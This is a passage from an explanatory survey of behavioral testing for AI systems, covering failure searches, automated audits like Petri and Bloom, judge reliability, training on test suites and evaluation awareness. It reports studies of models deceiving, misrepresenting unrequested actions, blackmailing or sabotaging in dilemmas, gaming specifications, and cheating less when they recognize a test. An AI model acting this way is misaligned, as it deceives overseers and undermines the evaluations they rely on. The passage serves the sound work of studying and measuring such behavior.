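The researchers also found that some searches mostly rediscover known failures because they start from failures in the log. On the driving task, one such search with DreamTest produced 36.8 failures per 50 runs, but 33 were exact copies. Counting the copies would have made this search look three times as good as the one that found 12.2 new failures.

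A failure may count as new even if it differs from an old one only in the fourth decimal place of one number, so Xu and colleagues also grouped the failures by how the run unfolded. DreamTest usually covered more groups than the simpler predictors, but not with every search program on the driving task.

### Tests that carry over to new policies

These searches look for the failures of one policy, and developers may retrain that policy next week. Betten and colleagues look for tests that are hard for policies in general. They run each candidate test on m strong policies and define

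difficulty = (number of policies that fail) / m, if at least one policy passes,

and difficulty = 0 if every policy fails. With 15 policies, a test that 14 of them fail scores 93%, but a test that all 15 fail scores 0, because it may be impossible. To keep the suite varied, they sort the tests by how differently the policies behave and how confident they are in their actions, and keep only the hardest test of each sort.

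The researchers tried the suites on 20 policies that had not been used to choose the tests. When the tests were solvable failures that MDPFuzz had found for a single policy, the new policies failed 88% of them in Space Invaders but only 24% in Breakout. Using 15 policies instead of one to choose the tests raised the new policies' failure rate by 5 to 17 percentage points across the four games.

Hard tests can therefore carry over to new policies. But the 20 new policies came from the same training algorithm as the 15 and played about equally well, so the experiment does not show whether the tests would suit policies trained another way.

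The rule against impossible tests can also exclude useful ones. If all 15 policies share a weakness, any test that exposes it in all of them scores 0, and the suite leaves it out. Adding a different kind of player to the group, such as a hand-designed planner similar to the Overcooked one, could keep some of these tests in the suite.

### Language models as test writers

A program can move a car two meters in a driving test and get another valid test, but changing a random word in a sentence often produces nonsense or changes the right answer. With AdaTest, a tool that Marco Tulio Ribeiro and Scott Lundberg introduced in 2022, a person starts with a few tests on a topic and a language model proposes similar ones. The tool runs these and lists the most likely failures first. The person discards invalid tests and keeps the useful ones, which become examples for the next round.

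The loop resembles fuzzing, since each round builds on the tests that came closest to failure. The person is the oracle and also steers the search, which can narrow it. In the Weaver study, students kept returning to areas they had already covered, even with a language model suggesting sentences.

Xing, Ma and colleagues (2025) automate most of this work in *AutoTestForge*. They estimate that an annotator needs about an hour to write five to seven templates by hand. In *AutoTestForge*, language models write the templates, and several models then vote on the label of each finished sentence. The tests exposed errors at an average rate of 30.9% on sentiment and 34.6% on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

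Voting can correct one model's mistake, but if most of the models misread "not uncommon" in the same way, the vote will produce the wrong label. The system under test would then appear to fail when it labeled those cases correctly. A high error rate is therefore good evidence against a system only if people have checked a sample of the labels.

### Audits by language models

A chatbot may behave well in its first reply and badly in its tenth, so testers also need to examine whole conversations. In October 2025, Anthropic released a tool for this called Petri. People write short "seed" instructions that describe what to investigate. A language model called the auditor then plays the user and simulates any software the tested model tries to use. A second model, the judge, scores the conversation for traits such as deception. According to Anthropic, the tool picks out the most concerning conversations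 for people to review.

Anthropic's *Petri* describes the tool's first trial, in which 111 seed instructions drew deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and cooperation with misuse from a group of 14 models. Anthropic has used the tool to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the set to 181 seeds. With two auditors and three judges, each tested model received 181 × 2 × 3 = 1,086 scores on each trait. Grok 4 stood out among the models of the time for taking unrequested actions and then misrepresenting them when questioned. Anthropic advises using the scores mainly to compare models, because their absolute size depends on how many seeds could bring out the behavior. A pass rate also depends on the mix of tests.

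*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) found that one of Petri's scores almost perfectly separated ordinary models from copies altered to no longer refuse harmful requests. These two groups are easy to tell apart, so the result does not show that the score can rank two carefully trained models.

Many models can detect when they are being tested. When Anthropic made test scenarios more realistic, the rate at which Claude models said they were being tested fell by a median of 47%. Several models also took fewer unrequested actions, probably because the opportunities now came later and among ordinary material, where the models missed them. A lower rate of these actions after such a change may therefore not mean better behavior.

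Petri explores many behaviors, whereas *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures how often one behavior occurs. The researcher describes the behavior, and language models write scenarios, act them out and score each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

To check Bloom, Gupta and colleagues secretly instructed copies of Claude models to show ten odd behaviors, one per copy. Bloom scored the instructed copy clearly higher than the ordinary model for nine of the behaviors. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model turned out to show about as often.

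The result also depends on which model acts out the scenarios. One instructed copy grew peppier as a conversation went on. It scored only about one point higher than the ordinary model when GPT-5 played the user, compared with about six points higher when other models did. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) likewise found that giving Petri's auditor a codebase sometimes reduced the behavior it brought out. An audit may therefore find nothing only because the auditor was not good at provoking the behavior.

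### How often the judges agree with people

Gupta and colleagues scored 40 conversations by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 possible judges. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably raised both correlations.

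A judge that scored every conversation two points too high could still have a rank correlation near 1, but it would push many of them over the threshold of 7. Gupta and colleagues therefore also compared low, middle and high scores, and found that Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently on the low and high scores.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) checked three judges that each look for one narrow behavior. A human reviewer examined ten audits per judge without seeing the judge's verdicts. Two judges agreed with the reviewer in all 18 cases the reviewer could decide. The third agreed in 7 of 10, and the researchers concluded that the reviewer had misread the scoring rules in the other three.

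These samples are small. By the bound for clean records, even ten agreements in ten random cases would be consistent with an error rate as high as 26%. The researchers therefore describe the check as a way to catch badly miscalibrated judges, not to measure the error rate precisely. The Petri 2.0 release gives results from three judges but does not compare them with human ratings.

### What people still have to decide

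Someone has to choose what a search program may vary, because allowing everything can produce failures that no agent could avoid. Knott and colleagues point out that an adversary controlling the second cook in Overcooked could stand at the serving counter so that nobody can deliver a soup. Every agent would then score zero, however good it was.

In a competitive game, an agent should expect its opponent to do everything possible to stop it. A cooperative agent can succeed only if its partner allows it to, so when an adversary plays the partner in a test, a person has to limit it to behavior that a real partner might show. If those limits are wrong, an agent that copes with the adversary may still fail with real people.

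A search space can also be too small. In DreamTest's parking task, 24 numbers describe the target space, the car's starting position and which other spaces are full. The search can try unusual combinations of these values, but it can't add a pedestrian behind the car.

People also choose the oracle, the rule that decides what counts as a failure. Pang and colleagues considered counting any sudden, inconsistent steering. To see whether such steering was dangerous, they forced a simulated car to steer fully left or right at random moments in 1,000 ten-second drives. The car never crashed when they did this in 1% of the video frames, and it crashed in 11.5% of the drives when they did it in 50%. They decided to count only severe outcomes such as collisions. This avoids many false alarms, but a search with that oracle won't flag a car that swerves constantly without hitting anything.

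People may disagree about whether a behavior is a fault even after an oracle has flagged it. The first Petri release lists whistleblowing among the misaligned behaviors it found. An audit can show how often a model reports apparent wrongdoing to outsiders, but people have to decide whether they want an assistant to do that, and how strong its evidence should be before it does.

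## When the tests become the target

Once people agree that a behavior is a fault, developers will want to fix it, often by training the policy on cases like the tests it failed. The pass rate then rises, but it may no longer measure what it did before.

### How a suite wears out

Suppose there are 1,000 ways to negate a compliment and a classifier handles 600 of them. A suite tests 40, and the classifier passes 24. If training fixes only the 16 failures, the pass rate rises from 60% to 100%, but the classifier's coverage of all 1,000 ways rises only from 60% to 61.6%. If training instead teaches the general rule, both figures reach 100%, so the suite gives the same result in both cases.

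Developers can also make a suite's scores less reliable by using it to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions each handle 60% of the forms, but not the same ones. With 40 tests, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, and the highest of the 20 scores will typically be about 74%. With 10,000 randomly drawn cases, the highest score would be about 61%.

Hand-written suites tend to lose their value sooner than averages do because they are small and their cases are fixed and often share a template. Memorizing episodes does little to raise a policy's mean reward if the next evaluation generates new ones. But memorization can raise an average over a fixed set of questions, so the number and freshness of the cases matter more than whether the result is a mean or a pass rate.

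A flaw in the scoring can inflate the mean even on new test cases. If a bug in Overcooked let a cook serve the same soup twice, the policy might well learn to exploit it, and mean reward would rise in every kitchen. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) studied language models that exploit such flaws and found a weak tendency for them to do so more often when set to reason for longer. A test suite usually becomes a little less informative with each round of fixes, whereas a mean can stay reliable for a long time and then become misleading as soon as the policy learns an exploit.

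### Training on HateCheck

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HateCheck*, tested how far training on a suite carries over. They took BERT models already trained on one of two collections of labeled tweets and trained them further on about half of HateCheck's sentences. In some runs they left out one of the 29 tests, in others every sentence about one of the seven groups of people, and in others one of the 11 broader classes of test, such as negation.

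The models improved greatly on new sentences from the tests they had trained on, and they also improved on the left-out tests and groups. Accuracy fell slightly on the left-out classes, though this drop could be due to chance. Performance on ordinary tweets fell significantly.

Left-out groups were easier than left-out tests, probably because HateCheck uses the same templates for every group. A model that has learned to flag "I hate immigrants" needs to learn little more to flag "I hate women". A left-out test has its own templates, though other tests in its class may be closely related to it.

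The models also picked up accidental patterns. In HateCheck, every sentence with extra spaces between its letters is hateful. One harmless tweet asked for a scholarship in this style, and the probability a model gave the correct label fell from 98% to 1% after the extra training. In another example, the training helped a model recognize a hateful tweet about men, a group that HateCheck does not cover. Luz de Araujo and Roth picked these examples from the tweets with large changes, so they don't show how common either effect was.

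According to *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), HateCheck's designers suggested that developers could train on cases similar to the tests their models failed, but warned that the new data might introduce other biases.

### Three more tasks

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, repeated the experiment with CheckList's suites for classifying sentiment, judging whether two questions mean the same thing, and answering questions about a passage. They trained BERT first on ordinary data, then on either the suite alone or a mixture of the suite and ordinary data.

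These are the results for two of the tasks, in percent. The suite pass rates are approximate and follow from the study's combined scores.

| | Ordinary data only | Then suite alone | Then mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sentiment:** ordinary accuracy | 91.7 | 82.3 | 90.8 |
| Tests included in training | 61 | 100 | 97 |
| Left-out tests | 61 | 91 | 89 |
| Left-out classes | 61 | 80 | 72 |
| **Passages:** ordinary accuracy | 84.6 | 3.8 | 83.4 |
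| Tests included in training | 56 | 90 | 97 |
| Left-out tests | 56 | 45 | 58 |
| Left-out classes | 56 | 34 | 51 |

In the first column, the three pass rates for each task are the same because the model had not trained on any tests.

Training sentiment models on the suite improved their results even on classes of tests left out of training, but somewhat reduced their accuracy on ordinary examples. A reading comprehension model passed about 90% of the tests it had trained for, but correctly answered fewer than 4% of ordinary questions.

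Some of the passage models learned to pass invariance tests by always giving the first word of the passage, a full stop or nothing at all. These tests used altered versions of ordinary passages, so the models gave the same useless answers to ordinary questions. They still answered nearly all the template questions correctly, because those had known answers and looked different.

Mixing in ordinary data prevented the collapse, but it did not improve results on left-out classes of passage tests. Training on one test can even make a related one harder. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" means the same with the names reversed, but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" does not. A model trained on only one of these patterns may give the same answer to both.

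Luz de Araujo and Roth advised against training on behavioral tests with the methods of the time. BERT is tiny by current standards, and a larger model might learn more of the general rule from the same examples. Anthropic has since run a similar comparison on much larger models.

### Teaching principles instead of answers

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that puts a model in fictional dilemmas where it can pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of runs.

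The researchers generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained copies of the model on responses that resisted the temptation. In some versions, the responses also discussed the ethics of the choice. Another dataset reversed the roles, so that a user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. Its size is in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

| Further training | Tokens | Unethical choices |
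|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, model resists | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

On this test, the last two models look equally good. But in automated audits of other situations, training on the similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score of those compared.

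The advice data differed from the other sets in quality as well as subject. A model had rewritten each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of unethical choices was 19%, so the experiment does not show that all broad material would work. But the effects of training on the narrow sets that included ethical reasoning did not carry over to the audits, so good reasoning about test-like cases was not enough.

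In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models could learn different values from identical examples of good behavior, depending on which documents about intended behavior they had been trained on first.

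Kutasov and colleagues still think direct training is sensible for a narrow fault, such as a particular trick for bypassing a model's safeguards. They object to it when the test stands for a broader problem, because training then removes the warning sign and may leave the problem in place.

### Models that recognize tests

A policy can also do well on a test because it recognizes the test and behaves differently. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (*EvalDetectBench*, 2026) asked 12 language models whether conversations came from tests or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. Because the researchers asked directly, the scores measure how well models can detect tests, not how often they consider the possibility unprompted.

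During audits, Anthropic looks in models' internal activity for signs that they recognize they are being tested. It found such signs connected to a choice the model made in 43% of conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how those choices would have differed without this recognition.

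A model's beliefs about a test can also make its results worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in comparable real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. A model that guesses the wrong purpose may therefore fail a test even though it would handle an equivalent situation well in real use.

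Some newer models may behave differently when a task mentions that it is a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to one task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick, tentative experiment with one task, but it suggests that a low cheating rate when Fable 5.2 is obviously being tested is weak evidence of its honesty elsewhere.

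Training on test-like cases may make models more likely to recognize tests. Anthropic suspected this had happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and left such cases out when training Claude Opus 4.5. An early version of Opus 4.5 was less likely than Sonnet 4.5 to mention being tested, but by the end of training it did so about as often. This recognition did not have a large effect on Opus 4.5's behavior. When researchers suppressed the internal signs of it, misbehavior rose only slightly, and only in some settings.

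### Remedies and their costs

Keeping tests secret prevents developers from training on them, whether deliberately or by accident. Published answers spread easily. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how answers to a web-search benchmark leak into papers, blog posts and code sites, where a model can find them during the test. But outsiders cannot check a secret suite for mistakes the way the XTAG researchers checked TSNLP, from which they removed 42 doubtful sentences. If developers see only a total score, they also lose the main benefit of behavioral tests, which is learning what to fix. Even a secret suite becomes less reliable if developers keep using it to choose between versions.

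Writing fresh variants of a test takes little effort, especially with templates, and guards against memorized answers. It does little to stop a model from passing by learning a pattern the tests share. The sentiment model that passed nearly 100% of the tests it had trained for was tested on new sentences built from familiar templates. Variants also may not prevent a model from recognizing that it is being tested. Anthropic withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios, according to a passage quoted in Willison (2025). The suite had many similar variants of three basic scenarios, and the model's responses often mentioned that it was in a test.

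Holding out whole categories gives better evidence that training has taught something general, but it takes a lot of work. Leaving out each of HateCheck's tests, groups and classes in turn required 47 splits of the data. Developers of a large model would usually have to choose a few categories in advance. They would also have to leave any faults in those categories unfixed, because a category is no longer held out once they train on its failures.

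A test is saturated when nearly every policy passes it. If two policies pass 98% and 99% of 200 tests, the second passes only two more, which is weak evidence that it is better. Replacing saturated tests can make policies easier to compare, but the new scores aren't directly comparable with older ones, and someone has to write and check the new oracles. A suite may also need replacing because models often recognize its tests, which is why Anthropic stopped using its blackmail scenarios as its main evidence about this kind of misbehavior.

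### Regression tests

Developers can still use a retired test as a regression test, rerunning it after every change to check that an old fault has not come back. For example, a failure on the date function's test for 29 February would show that someone had broken the leap-year rule again, though a pass would not show that the function handles every date correctly.

Training on a test makes it a poor measure of general ability, but the test can still detect regressions. Suppose developers train a car on dozens of scenes in which it must wait for a stopped school bus. Passing those scenes is then weak evidence of how the car treats other unusual vehicles. But if the next version moves off too early in one of them, it has lost something the previous version could do.

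Learned policies need this check because retraining can change behavior that nobody meant to change. When Luz de Araujo and Roth trained models to pass HateCheck, the models got worse at classifying ordinary tweets, a decline that a developer who ran only HateCheck would have missed.

Anthropic built a test of this kind from 260 points in real conversations where earlier Claude models had behaved sycophantically. A new model responds at each point, and another model grades the response. Anthropic thinks an improvement on this test probably reflects a real change in behavior, because the messages came from actual users. It adds that a model may have become less sycophantic only in these kinds of conversation, and that the pass rate probably understates how well the model normally does, because the cases are unusually hard.

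A single saved case can keep passing while the fault returns in a slightly different form, so developers should keep several variants of each case. They should also report regression results separately from results on new tests, since a policy that passes 500 old tests but fails half of 100 new ones still has an overall pass rate of about 92%.
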